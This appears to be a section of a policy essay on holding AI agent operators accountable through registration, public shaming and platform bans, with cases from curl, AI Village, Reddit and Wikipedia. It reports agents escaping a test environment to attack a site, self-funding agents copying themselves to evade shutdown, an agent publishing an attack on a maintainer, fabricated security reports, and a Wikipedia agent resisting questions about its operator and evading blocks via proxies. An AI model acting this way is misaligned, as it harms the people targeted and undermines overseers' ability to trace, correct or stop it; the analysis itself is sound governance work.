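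The effect on abuse was small. According to the Korea Communications Commission, the regulator, 13.9% of comments were abusive in 2007 and 13.0% were a year later. Two years of data aren't enough to tell how much of that change the rule caused. Daegon Cho and Alessandro Acquisti of Carnegie Mellon University later found a larger drop in swearing overall, but little change among the people who commented most.

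The rule also gave websites a reason to collect identity data. In July 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, in a country of some 50 million people. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down in August 2012. It found no clear reduction in illegal posts, noted that users had moved to foreign sites, and reasoned that the authorities could trace offenders afterward instead of identifying everyone beforehand.

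A likely reason for the weak effect is that the rule made commenters easier to identify without making anyone more likely to pursue them. If hardly any victims sue, knowing every commenter's name barely raises the expected penalty. Registering the operators of AI agents would have the same weakness. It might deter even less, because an abusive commenter knows what they are posting, whereas a careless operator would have to be worried enough to start checking what their agent does.

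### Identifiers and registration for agents

Proposals for agents mostly involve labelling the software. Chan (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, suggested giving each running instance of an AI system an ID, much as every Boeing 747 has its own registration, and making information about that instance available to whoever deals with it. The case for IDs is strongest where a system handles money or contacts real people. *Visibility into AI Agents*, from the same year, goes further by proposing identifiers that could link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and its deployer. A platform could then act against one troublesome agent without blocking all the others, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares to stopping a single process on a computer.

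An identifier doesn't necessarily contain a name. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours identifiers that software generates cryptographically, which are unique without any central registry. These could show that the agent posting today holds the same key as the one that posted yesterday. But if an operator can generate a new identifier for free, a platform gains very little by banning the old one. The Linux Foundation (2026) is backing the Agent Name Service, which builds on the domain name system, the internet's directory of website addresses. It announced the plan in June, and the project launched on 10 November. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which reviewed such schemes a year earlier, concluded that it was too early to tell whether they would work at scale.

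In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026, and it is pending in committee. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that companies providing agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission before their agents could use special interfaces on large platforms, and that the commission could remove companies from the register. The standards agency NIST would identify or develop ways to verify an agent's identity and actions. The bill is mainly about competition, and a summary of the draft from Warner's office (2026) emphasises opening digital markets to agents that are loyal to their users. Its drafters assumed that people get their agents from a company, so it fits poorly with someone running free software at home. It also leaves out agents that control a browser and use a site as the user would, so an unregistered agent could still reach a platform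 that way.

China went further in June 2026, when its market regulator published national standards that include a single identity framework for all AI agents, according to *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026). A national identity service was due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026, according to He et al., who work for organisations involved in building it.

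The Chinese service separates the operator's name from the agent. A person proves their identity once, including a face check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry sends a reference number, but no name, to the State Information Center, a separate government body. The person then registers each of their agents with the center, which issues it a digital credential. When the agent contacts a service that requires accountability, it presents proof that a verified person registered it, and the service keeps a record without learning who that person is. To trace the agent to that person, a legal authority has to compel the center to hand over the reference number and then compel the ministry to match it to a name.

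This is meant to address privacy, the main objection to registration. A person or small business may have good reason not to reveal their identity to every platform their agent visits, and the Korean breach showed the risk of letting platforms collect it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that IDs could help attackers target particular agents and their users. With the Chinese design, a hacker who broke into a platform would find no names.

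But both halves of the record belong to the same state. He and colleagues acknowledge that a government able to compel both bodies can identify anyone, and that no technical barrier prevents an improper trace. They say such a system should not be used where courts can't restrain the tracing authority, and leave open whether China's courts can. One alternative is to require several independent parties to combine cryptographic keys before anyone can recover a name. This protects better against abuse, though the state would probably appoint the parties. Another is the European Union's digital identity wallet, which lets users decide what, if anything, to reveal. The marker method avoids registration but misses agents whose operators run the language model themselves.

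The Chinese service is also voluntary, so the people most likely to sign up already take responsibility for their agents. He and colleagues expect other services to create pressure to register by refusing agents without credentials. They also write that a person who never links an agent to themselves is not responsible for it. If courts accepted that, operators would have a good reason never to register. Registration is more promising if platforms require operators to put their name to an agent before it can do anything there, though the platforms would still have to tell unregistered agents from humans.

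### When an agent names its operator

Sometimes the agent gives a name for its operator, as TomWikiAssist did on Wikipedia, but this is weak evidence. The language model may be repeating accurate information from its instructions or making the name up. A malicious operator could also write somebody else's name into the agent's personality file.

An agent can give muddled information about who deployed it, as MJ Rathbun did. It wrote in a comment that it had been "deployed by MJ (crabby-rathbun)", but crabby-rathbun was the agent's own user account. It then described instructions that "MJ" had given it after the attack. Shambaugh quoted the comment in his third instalment, archived by the AI Incident Database, but thought it was confused and advised against reading much into it.

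He had a better test for anyone who claimed to be the operator. They were to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This proves that they control the account but doesn't establish their legal name, and it works only on people who want to come forward. If the person an agent names denies any connection, someone has to check the platform's or provider's records. A court can order that check before anyone pays damages, but a crowd can start shaming the person within minutes, so shaming is much more likely to punish the wrong person.

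Digital credentials would help, because an agent can't produce a valid signature with a key it doesn't have. But thieves can steal keys, and in the Chinese system an agent shares its key with any helper agents it starts, so the signature can't show which of them acted. An operator might also pay someone else to register. He and colleagues acknowledge that tracing an agent to a specific legal person does not guarantee that this person is responsible.

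### Agents without an owner

Someone might set up an agent on a rented server, lose interest and forget about it. The agent keeps running only while somebody's card pays for the server and the model, so it still has an owner in practice, and the billing records lead to that person.

An agent that escapes its owner's control still has an owner. OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environment when they attacked Hugging Face, and California sued the company over the attack in November 2026. Lopez (2026) points out in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that the state knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI.

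An agent that pays its own costs is the harder case. Qu and colleagues describe how one might develop. The agent first earns at least as much as it spends on servers and model use, and keeps the money in a cryptocurrency wallet. A hosting company can still stop it at that point by closing its account. It becomes much harder to stop once it can rent new servers and copy itself onto them faster than anyone takes the copies down. Eventually it might also rewrite its own code to get around new obstacles. Qu and colleagues found no fully independent agent in April 2026, and Lopez wrote in November that nobody had documented one that had copied itself to its own server and controlled its own funds.

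Qu and colleagues doubt that liability would prevent such agents, because it requires an owner whom the law can find and keep within its reach. Some people would release one as an experiment or out of conviction, whatever the legal risk. But deterrence only has to work once, when a person decides whether to release the agent. If that person expects investigators to trace the first server or the first payment back to them, the threat of a lawsuit can still affect the decision, even if they could no longer stop the agent by the time it caused harm.

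Once the agent is running, the remaining option is to go after its resources, much as a court seizes a ship. Leibo and colleagues argue that society needs a stable way to reach an agent whose owner is missing, perhaps through a registration or a cryptographic address. Qu and colleagues also consider fines and compulsory insurance for the agent. They would also hold liable the people who enabled or profited from it, since otherwise anyone could avoid blame by declaring their agent independent. Seizing the agent's money may be difficult because no central authority can disable a cryptocurrency wallet. A court would have more success with the companies that sell the agent computing power, because they can cut it off without knowing who released it.

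## Public shaming by communities

Anyone can criticise an operator in public without a court order or a platform's permission, so shaming is usually the first sanction for careless deployment. For the criticism to hurt, someone has to notice what the agent did and connect it to an operator. Other people then have to care, and the operator has to have a reputation among those people and want to keep it.

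### Where shaming fails

People can easily notice when an agent publishes an attack on a named person, but it is much harder to notice when an agent submits something that resembles competent work. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. In May 2025 the project received a detailed report of a security flaw, with demonstration code and debugger output. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk Stenberg gave at the FOSDEM conference, reports that the supposedly flawed function did not exist and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg admitted to wasting far too much time on it. He now looks for clues such as excessive politeness, perfect English and titles capitalised like headlines. None of these proves much, because an honest person might use AI to translate a report they had researched themselves.

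Connecting the agent to a person can be impossible, as it has been with MJ Rathbun. But shaming doesn't always require a legal name. Someone who has contributed to open-source projects under the same username for ten years has a good deal to lose if it is ridiculed, though a username created last week is easy to replace.

Most bad contributions also have almost no audience. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests (proposed code changes) that maintainers had marked as AI slop. AI slop is low-quality AI-generated material submitted in volume with little or no checking. Maintainers mark a pull request by adding a label or writing "slop" into the title, which is itself a mild form of shaming. The search found 1,786 such pull requests in 76 projects, and two projects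 accounted for about 42% of them. The median one received a single comment, counting comments from bots.

The 1,074 people who submitted the marked pull requests mostly had little reputation at stake. The median author had only one in the dataset. Public marking may have deterred some of them from submitting more, but people who tried it once and got bored would leave the same record. If they were never going to do it again, shaming could only have deterred the few people watching.

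Criticism of an agent may never reach its operator, because the agent can reply on its own. Stenberg complained that when he questioned a report, he got an instant apology for the misunderstanding, apparently written by a chatbot and relayed by a person. The agent MJ Rathbun apologised within a day of attacking Scott Shambaugh, while its operator, by their own account, did little more than tell it to be more professional.

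### The curl project tries one sanction after another

Stenberg has used more of the available sanctions than almost anyone, and has written about the results on his blog. His project, curl, is an unusually prominent target. *The pressure*, on daniel.haxx.se, estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions, games consoles and other devices. From April 2019 the project paid bounties for reports of security flaws through HackerOne, a site that handles such reports. Payments ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. The programme confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000.

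In its early years, more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people asked chatbots to find a flaw and submitted the output without checking it. Many of them probably pasted the text into a form themselves rather than running autonomous agents. But the incentives are much the same, since the sender saves time by leaving the checking to a volunteer.

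Stenberg first added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI. According to Brockmeier, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. People were also reluctant to disclose AI use in the GitHub data. Raskin and colleagues found that 13.9% of authors disclosed it at the outset and another 1.6% did so when a maintainer asked. People who disclose their AI use open themselves to criticism, and they become the easiest targets if the project also ridicules those who submit AI slop.

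Stenberg also banned people who sent in AI-generated reports, but they could open a new account the next day. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation score when a project rejects their report, but Stenberg had earlier called a single reduction a very small nudge.

He then tried ridicule. The project already published reports after dealing with them, and Stenberg kept a public list of the worst AI-generated ones. As late as January 2026, he promised on daniel.haxx.se to "immediately ban and publicly ridicule everyone who submits AI slop". Brockmeier paraphrased him as saying that public shaming worked to some degree but not enough to end the reports. Stenberg gave no figures for how many people it discouraged. A ridiculed reporter could presumably return under another name, as a banned one could.

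Stenberg finally ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, and the project moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub. On 4 February he posted that ending the bounty might not make much difference. Later that month, however, he wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026), on daniel.haxx.se, that the flood had "dried out substantially". He wasn't sure whether the end of the bounty or the move was responsible, since the people sending slop might not have found the new address yet.

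The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without a bounty. Stenberg had complained, among other things, that GitHub gave him no way to publish a report marked as invalid or to tag it as slop. A project that wants to shame careless reporters needs a platform that lets it make their reports public.

### Why the slop stopped

After the project returned to HackerOne, it received more reports than ever, and they were much better. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, April 2026) that slop was no longer a problem and that 15–16% of reports were again describing real vulnerabilities. When someone asked him on social media what the project had changed, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed."

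| Period | Share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities | Number of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | above 15% | less than half the 2025 rate |
| 2025 | below 5% | more than double that of earlier years |
| April 2026 | 15–16% | about double the 2025 rate |

The project had in fact made a change by ending its bounty for reported flaws. The bounty had probably attracted people who cared about the money and not about their standing among security researchers. People who still report flaws get only credit, and they may be more sensitive to ridicule. Judging by the timing alone, the end of the bounty could explain some of the improvement.

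Comparisons with other projects give more support to Stenberg's explanation. HackerOne's figures for the year before the bounty ended show that reports to curl rose sharply while reports to Ruby, Node and Rails stayed flat or fell slightly. Those three projects also paid bounties, so a bounty alone doesn't cause a surge in reports. A member of the FOSDEM audience whose project had never paid a bounty described a 600% increase in reports, so a bounty isn't necessary for a surge either.

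Curl had more trouble with bad reports than its peers even though its leader, Stenberg, mocked them in public, which suggests that ridicule is not a strong deterrent. This is weak evidence, because he was responding to a flood of reports that might have been worse without the mockery. But reports also improved at other projects in 2026. When Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether others were seeing the same change as curl, people from more than two dozen projects said yes, including Firefox, Python, the Linux kernel and Ruby. The poll was informal, and only people who saw the question could answer. Still, better AI models could have improved the reports sent to all these projects, while it is hard to see how curl's ridicule or the end of its bounty could have.

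Reports remained better in quality, but they kept arriving in large numbers. By May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The project accepted no reports in July, a break that Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026), on daniel.haxx.se. In October, his *ignore the slop* (2026) described made-up reports as practically gone since the spring, even though all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI. That same week, his newsletter *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026 mentioned about ten new reports a day.

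People had not necessarily become more careful. In the newsletter, Stenberg described a steep rise in AI-assisted pull requests with long generated explanations, and suspected that some contributors did not understand the changes their own agents had made. In November, *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reviewed 45 supposed vulnerabilities found by a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic, which curl had asked to join. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. Stenberg put the usual share of ordinary bugs among 2026's vulnerability reports at about 43%. Adding the confirmed vulnerabilities leaves roughly two in five reports that identified no new problem, although some of these were duplicates.

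It seems, then, that better models made unchecked reports less harmful. That would make shaming less effective, because people can be embarrassed about sending nonsense, but hardly about sending a correct report that happens to be the tenth that day. Stenberg no longer calls the reports slop. Instead of ridiculing people, he has limited each contributor to two open pull requests, whether or not they use AI. He has also moved all but the most serious security reports into public view so that more people can help with them (*Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026).

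### Operators with a name to protect

Criticism had a much clearer effect on AI Village, a project run by the non-profit Sage. The project gives a group of AI agents a shared goal and their own computers and email accounts, and publishes what they do. On Christmas Day 2025 the goal was to do random acts of kindness. One agent found the email address of Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, in the public record of a code change and sent him a long message of thanks. Pike responded with an obscene post on the social network Bluesky, saying he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry.

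Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, traced the message through the project's records and published a timeline the next day. He objected less to the agents' mistakes than to letting them email strangers without anyone reviewing the messages first. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, replied that the team had told the agents not to send unsolicited email, citing Pike's reaction and other people's responses, which had been more negative than the team expected.

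Operators rarely say so plainly that criticism changed their behaviour. The team had already known about the problem for at least a month. In November it had reported that its agents had sent about 300 emails in two weeks to charities and games journalists. Most contained factual errors, though many would not have arrived because the agents had also invented most of the addresses. Binksmith conceded that the team should probably have changed the instructions then. The emails to charities were arguably worse than a thank-you note, but Pike is famous among programmers, and his complaint quickly reached the front of their discussion sites. Someone at a small charity who complained about a strange email would not have had that audience.

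The criticism changed one instruction but did not end the experiment. In *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'*, Hawking quoted Binksmith as still calling it "generally valuable and important" to watch how agents pursue open-ended goals. That seems a reasonable outcome if the aim is to get operators to supervise their agents, since an operator can improve supervision and still carry on with an experiment.

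At the University of Zurich, private complaints achieved less than public ones. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers there posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The researchers wanted to test how persuasive a language model could be, and they didn't tell the forum's users. Some accounts used false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

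The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after finishing it. The moderators complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning but didn't stop publication. The moderators then told the forum's users in late April 2025. Within days, the press had covered the experiment worldwide, Reddit's chief legal officer had called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands, and the university had said that the researchers would not publish their results.

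Public criticism and the threat of legal action came at almost the same time, so nobody can say which was decisive. The researchers also said they had read each comment before it was posted, so unlike a careless operator, they knew what they were posting and thought it justified. As with AI Village, people could name the organisation involved. The moderators did not disclose the researchers' names, but the university still had to answer to students, funders and other scientists.

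### Denouncement lists

Some open-source projects have tried to make shaming more systematic. Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, has a policy under the heading "Bad AI drivers will be denounced". The project puts people who submit obvious AI slop on a public list, blocks them from contributing again, and invites other projects to consult the list.

The list runs on Vouch, a tool that Ghostty's creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, released in February 2026. Willison (2026), in *Vouch*, described it as a response to the flood of worthless AI-generated pull requests. According to the instructions by mitchellh, in *Vouch*, a project keeps a plain text file with one username per line. A minus sign before a name marks that person as denounced, and a maintainer can add a reason, such as "Submitted AI slop". Maintainers can also denounce someone by writing a one-word comment on an issue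 that person opened. The software can then automatically close that person's pull requests, and it can read other projects' lists.

The lists could become a deterrent if projects share them. A ban from one project has little effect on a stranger, but a listing that dozens of projects read could end someone's chances of contributing to any of them. A mistaken listing would also do more harm. Hashimoto leaves each project to decide whom to denounce and with what consequences, so a project that imports another's list is relying on standards it did not set. In *Show HN*, rosslazer announced a website that goes further, collecting Vouch files from across GitHub and calculating a reputation score for each user, with more weight given to vouches from popular projects.

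The list identifies accounts, not people, so it does not deter an operator who is willing to open a new account. A project using Vouch can address this by refusing anyone who has not been vouched for, but that is closer to access control than to shaming.

Few projects have followed Ghostty. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, counted 188 measures against AI slop in 281 open-source policies on AI contributions. Of these, 3 (1.6%) involved denouncing users and 39 involved banning or blocking them. The count probably understates how common shaming is, since maintainers can mock a bad contribution without a written policy.

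### Measured effects outside AI

No study has measured whether shaming makes people supervise their AI agents. The closest evidence comes from studies of employers, tax debtors and people who harass others online.

In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, began issuing press releases about employers that had broken its rules. According to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*, it did this for fines of at least $40,000 and sent the releases to local media and trade publications. Employers fined just above that threshold are probably much like those fined just below it. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this similarity to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the violations themselves. One press release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 additional inspections would have, and injuries also fell. JLC's *Study* reports the improvement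 at other facilities as 73%.

This effect is large, and it appeared among employers other than the one OSHA shamed. Shaming would have to work the same way on operators who release an agent only once. But the conditions were favourable. OSHA had inspected the workplace and established a violation before publicising it. The evidence also suggests that employers improved because they feared a costly response from their workers. According to the American Economic Association's summary, weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce the effect. A university or company that runs agents also depends on people who could make trouble for it, but someone running an agent at home usually doesn't.

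Ricardo Perez-Truglia and Ugo Troiano tested shaming on individuals in a 2018 study. They sent letters to 34,334 people in three US states who had not paid their taxes, and randomly varied the contents. Some letters drew more attention to the debt being public. This made people who owed less than $2,500 more likely to pay, but had no significant effect on people who owed more. Reminders of the financial penalties made people more likely to pay regardless of how much they owed.

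One reading is that people will pay only a limited amount to avoid embarrassment. If so, shaming would be a promising deterrent for hobbyists with a single agent, who could avoid embarrassment by reading a few posts a day. It would be less promising for a business running thousands of agents, which would have to hire people to read the posts. However, people with large debts may also have been less able to pay, which shaming could not change.

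In an experiment published in 2017, the political scientist Kevin Munger tested whether the effect of shaming depends on who does it. He found 242 white men on Twitter who had used a racist slur to harass someone, and replied from accounts he controlled that such language hurts real people. Some of these accounts appeared to belong to white men and others to Black men, and some had many more followers than others. Only rebukes from accounts that appeared to belong to white men and had many followers significantly reduced the harassers' use of the slur.

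If agent operators resemble the study's subjects, they will respond best to criticism from members of their own group. Pike's post condemned AI companies in general, so an AI enthusiast could have dismissed it as hostility to the technology. Willison uses AI tools constantly and had one help him investigate the email to Pike, so his objection was harder to attribute to prejudice. However, the study covers only one polite message about one word, and supervising an agent takes more effort than choosing a different word.

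### Wrong targets, pile-ons and attention

A crowd can easily shame the wrong person. In April 2013, Reddit users trying to identify the Boston Marathon bombers named Sunil Tripathi, a student who had gone missing a month earlier and had nothing to do with the attack. His family received a stream of abuse. Members of Brown University's rowing programme later spotted his body in the water in Providence. People made a milder version of the same error in the AI Village case. The email to Pike was signed with the model's name, Claude Opus 4.5, and Willison saw several people blame Anthropic, which makes the model but had no part in the experiment.

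Maintainers can also be wrong about what counts as AI slop. Among the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues examined, maintainers gave no reason in 439 cases, and in 117 the only reason was that the work looked AI-generated. In another 82, they relied on the contributor's profile, such as a new account that had opened several pull requests in a short time, which an enthusiastic beginner might also do. Only 4.1% of contributors protested, which the researchers treat as partial reassurance, but a beginner whose first pull request is returned with "slop" in its title may well leave without arguing.

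Even when a community shames the right person, nobody decides how severe the punishment should be. In December 2013 Justine Sacco, who worked in public relations and had about 170 Twitter followers, posted a tasteless joke about AIDS before boarding a flight to South Africa. By the time she landed, tens of thousands of people had each condemned her in a sentence or two, and she soon lost her job. The psychologists Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin found in 2018 that observers approved of an angry comment when it stood alone, but thought worse of the same comment when many others had joined in, partly because they felt sorry for the offender.

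This is a particular problem for careless operators, who have usually failed to check something. A crowd that is angry about AI in general may punish them as severely as it would punish someone who set out to harass a stranger. If public shaming becomes known for being excessive, that could also discourage operators from coming forward after something has gone wrong. The MJ Rathbun operator came forward after Shambaugh had offered anonymity.

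Operators and their agents can also use shaming, and people who criticise operators under their own names risk attacks like the one on Shambaugh. An agent can write such posts all day, and a volunteer has to read each one and decide whether to answer.

Some operators want the attention that public shaming brings. Someone who calls their agent a social experiment may be pleased to see it at the top of Hacker News, and if they are anonymous, their reputation doesn't suffer. In that case, public outrage makes careless deployment more attractive. Maintainers have long advised each other not to feed trolls, which Raskin and colleagues suggest may be one reason so many maintainers close AI slop without comment. But a careless newcomer who gets no explanation doesn't learn what they did wrong.

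Shaming can work quickly and at little expense. AI Village changed its instructions within days, and nobody had to hire a lawyer or persuade a platform to act. Courts would probably award nothing for an unwanted thank-you email, so criticism may be the only sanction for harms that small. Criticism can also inform operators. Binksmith's team had underestimated how much strangers would mind, and many hobbyists have probably never considered the question. Hearing the objection may be enough to make such operators change their behavior.

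Most of the objections are to naming people hastily, and critics can avoid some of the damage by checking first. Willison used the project's records to establish which agent had written to Pike and who ran it. He directed his criticism at the decision to let agents email strangers, and added the operator's reply to his article. He could do this in about a day because AI Village publishes nearly everything its agents do. If an operator published nothing, the same checks could take weeks, and most of the audience would have lost interest.

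## Platform bans and other forms of exclusion

A project can refuse an agent's work even if the operator doesn't care about being shamed and there is no one to sue. Refusals range from closing one submission to blocking every contributor the project doesn't know, and who makes the decision depends on how broad the refusal is.

| Refusal applies to | Who decides | How an operator can carry on |
|---|---|---|
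| One submission | A maintainer or moderator | Submit something else |
| One account, within a project or forum | Maintainers or moderators | Try another project, or open a new account |
| One account, across the platform | Platform staff, or volunteer administrators on Wikipedia | Open a new account |
| A network address | Platform staff, or volunteer administrators on Wikipedia | Connect from another address |
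| All newcomers or outsiders | Maintainers or moderators | Earn admission, or go elsewhere |

Closing a submission is the mildest and most common response. In the GitHub data that Raskin and colleagues collected, projects closed 97.9% of the 1,786 pull requests marked as AI slop without merging them, half of those within about six and a half hours. They merged only 11. Maintainers did most of this by hand. The testing tool Vitest automates some of it. When maintainers label a submission "maybe automated", it closes after three days unless a real person responds, which tests whether anyone is paying attention to the agent.

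Maintainers can block an account from their own project, but only GitHub can close it across the whole site. Reddit divides the power similarly between a forum's moderators and the company. An account can also be "shadow-banned", so that its owner still sees the posts but nobody else does. The University of Zurich researchers who tested AI-written arguments on Change My View said they lost 21 of their first 34 accounts this way within two weeks, and they carried on with the other 13.

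Blocking a network address stops someone from opening a new account on the same connection, and email providers use shared blocklists of addresses for a similar purpose. Address blocking works best against an agent on a rented server, since few human readers connect from one. But an operator can pay for a residential proxy, which routes traffic through other people's home connections, and a platform that blocks those addresses may also shut out the households.

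Some projects now refuse all outside contributions. The drawing tool tldraw automatically closes every outside pull request, and will do so until GitHub offers better ways to manage them. Jaeger, a tool for monitoring software, is less strict and limits how many pull requests a new contributor can have open at once. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied the rules of 67 prominent open-source projects and organisations and found a broader shift from reviewing contributions after they arrive to deciding which ones to admit for review, for instance by requiring contributors to get an idea approved first.

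A code-hosting platform can also set rules on AI contributions for every project it hosts. Codeberg, a non-profit alternative to GitHub, recently changed its terms to ban contributions generated by language models. The programming language Zig had already moved there from GitHub. Its maintainers expected the move to reduce violations of their own AI ban, because GitHub promoted its AI tools heavily. The developer Armin Ronacher objects that Codeberg should be willing to host "the Open Source software of tomorrow", and argues that language models could help open-source developers take power from large corporations.

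### Who answers for a machine account

GitHub's terms of service, in force since 27 April 2026, require a human to create every account. That person may set up a "machine account" for automated tasks. Several people may direct the machine account, but its owner is "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions". Each person may have one free machine account in addition to one free personal account.

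An operator therefore can't keep an account by arguing that the agent acted alone. But these terms are a contract between GitHub and the owner, and whether a victim can recover damages is a separate question. The terms require only a valid email address at sign-up, and a real name is optional unless the account is paid or belongs to an organisation. So GitHub may not know who the responsible human is, and anyone with several email addresses can easily get around the limit of one machine account.

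### What open-source projects have put in writing

Hora and colleagues gathered their 281 AI policies from the 2,000 most popular GitHub projects and 36 other well-known projects and organisations. They found that 83.3% of the policies permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. Permission usually comes with conditions. About two-thirds of the policies require a person to be closely involved, for instance by reviewing and testing the code. The human contributor is explicitly accountable for the code under 43.4% of the policies, and none exempts the contributor from accountability.

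Of the 188 measures against AI slop in these policies, 48.4% close pull requests, 20.8% ban or block users, and 13.8% disallow autonomous agents. At most 14% of the policies threaten a ban (39 measures), and at most 9% rule out autonomous agents (26 measures). In practice, more projects than that exclude unsupervised agents, because an agent running alone can't satisfy a rule that a person must understand the code.

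A few projects address agents directly. The maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, tell any agent without human oversight not to contribute and to update its memory to avoid the project in future. The maintainers of DSPy, a toolkit for building software on language models, ask the agent to have its user submit the work instead, and warn that the account may be permanently banned. An agent whose operator is merely careless may well follow these instructions, which would save the maintainers some work. But the operator might never hear about it, and so would be no more careful about where the agent went next.

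Hora and colleagues counted rules but did not measure their effects. They ask whether bans and limits on newcomers reduce bad contributions, and whether projects that use them can sustain themselves. Yang and colleagues did not test effectiveness either, and they note that written rules may differ from what maintainers do.

The timing of the rules doesn't show whether bans deter slop. In a separate search, Hora and colleagues found 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, 84 of them created in 2026. Over the same period, the number of new pull requests marked as slop in the data from Raskin and colleagues rose from 62 in January to 342 in May, and stayed near that level through July. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that bans failed, because projects probably wrote rules in response to increasing slop, and a maintainer with a rule to enforce may mark more of it. The plateau after May is equally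 hard to interpret.

The same data do give an upper limit on what banning people after a first offence could achieve. The 1,786 pull requests came from 1,074 accounts. If every project had banned each account immediately after its first marked pull request, and nobody had opened a replacement account, the bans would have prevented at most 712 pull requests, or 40%. The other 1,074 were first offences, which only a barrier to newcomers or the fear of a ban could have prevented.

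### TomWikiAssist

Wikipedia's best-documented case of an autonomous agent shows how much a block can do. In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting and created several new ones. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes the account's article on Long Bets as a competent summary that might have passed a casual review. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March.

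The agent then disclosed that it ran on OpenClaw and used Anthropic's model Claude. It added a notice to its user page that an AI agent operated the account, and took responsibility for checking its own sources. Wikipedia's rules at the time prohibited using a language model to write new articles from scratch, and the site requires operators to get approval before running a bot. An editor blocked the account.

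A blocked account can normally still write on its own talk page. Less than a week after blocking TomWikiAssist, an editor asked it there what its purpose had been. The agent replied at length a day later and included the full name of its supposed operator. Nobody has publicly confirmed the name, and The Wikipedian got no reply from the person believed to be the operator. After further exchanges, the agent wrote a complaint accusing an editor of incivility for calling it a "clanker", a derogatory word for a robot. It also argued that asking who ran it was an attack on a private individual. The block kept it from filing a formal complaint, so it asked any uninvolved editor to consider filing one. Wikipedia then removed its access to the talk page too.

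After the block, the agent kept posting elsewhere. On a blog hosted by GitHub, it called the block "fair" but portrayed the editors who had questioned it as hostile. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes its complaint that it had been "interrogated about whether I was real enough". It also posted about the dispute on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, where another agent offered sympathetic advice.

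The block therefore protected Wikipedia, but there is no sign that it deterred the operator. The agent was still running a week later, and an editor found public code records suggesting that the operator had modified it during that time. If so, the operator chose to keep it running after the block.

On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It made AI-generated edits across a range of articles, connected through residential proxies and ignored warnings. It went quiet when editors confronted it, and Wikipedia blocked it too. There is no evidence that the same person ran both accounts. An operator comparing them might conclude that disclosing an agent is a mistake, since TomWikiAssist's disclosure only confirmed what the volunteers suspected. A ban that mainly affects agents that identify themselves encourages operators to hide them.

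The following week, Wikipedia had a stricter rule that bars contributors from adding text generated by a language model to any article, new or old, though they may still use one to suggest refinements to their own writing. Adair (2026) reported in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that more than 40 editors had discussed the change and overwhelmingly supported it. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the rule, pointed out that an agent can run 24 hours a day and cause far more disruption than a human editor. Although the rule makes blocks easier to justify, a blocked account is still as easy to replace as before.

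### Why cheap accounts make bans weak

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) models strangers who meet repeatedly in random pairs and can each either cooperate with or cheat the other. If everyone had one permanent name, people could refuse to cooperate with known cheats, and cheating would soon stop being worthwhile. But if new names are free, a cheat can discard the old one and return as a newcomer.

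The threat of a bad reputation deters people only if being a newcomer is also unpleasant. If a community trusts strangers immediately, anyone with a bad record will return under a new identity. Friedman and Resnick describe a convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members until they have earned a reputation. Honest newcomers suffer along with returning cheats. They proved that in a large community where people occasionally misbehave by mistake, no other convention can sustain much more cooperation.

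A community could instead charge an entry fee and trust newcomers from the start. That avoids mistreating them but excludes people for whom joining isn't worth the fee. Either way, a banned person would have to earn trust again or pay another fee to return.

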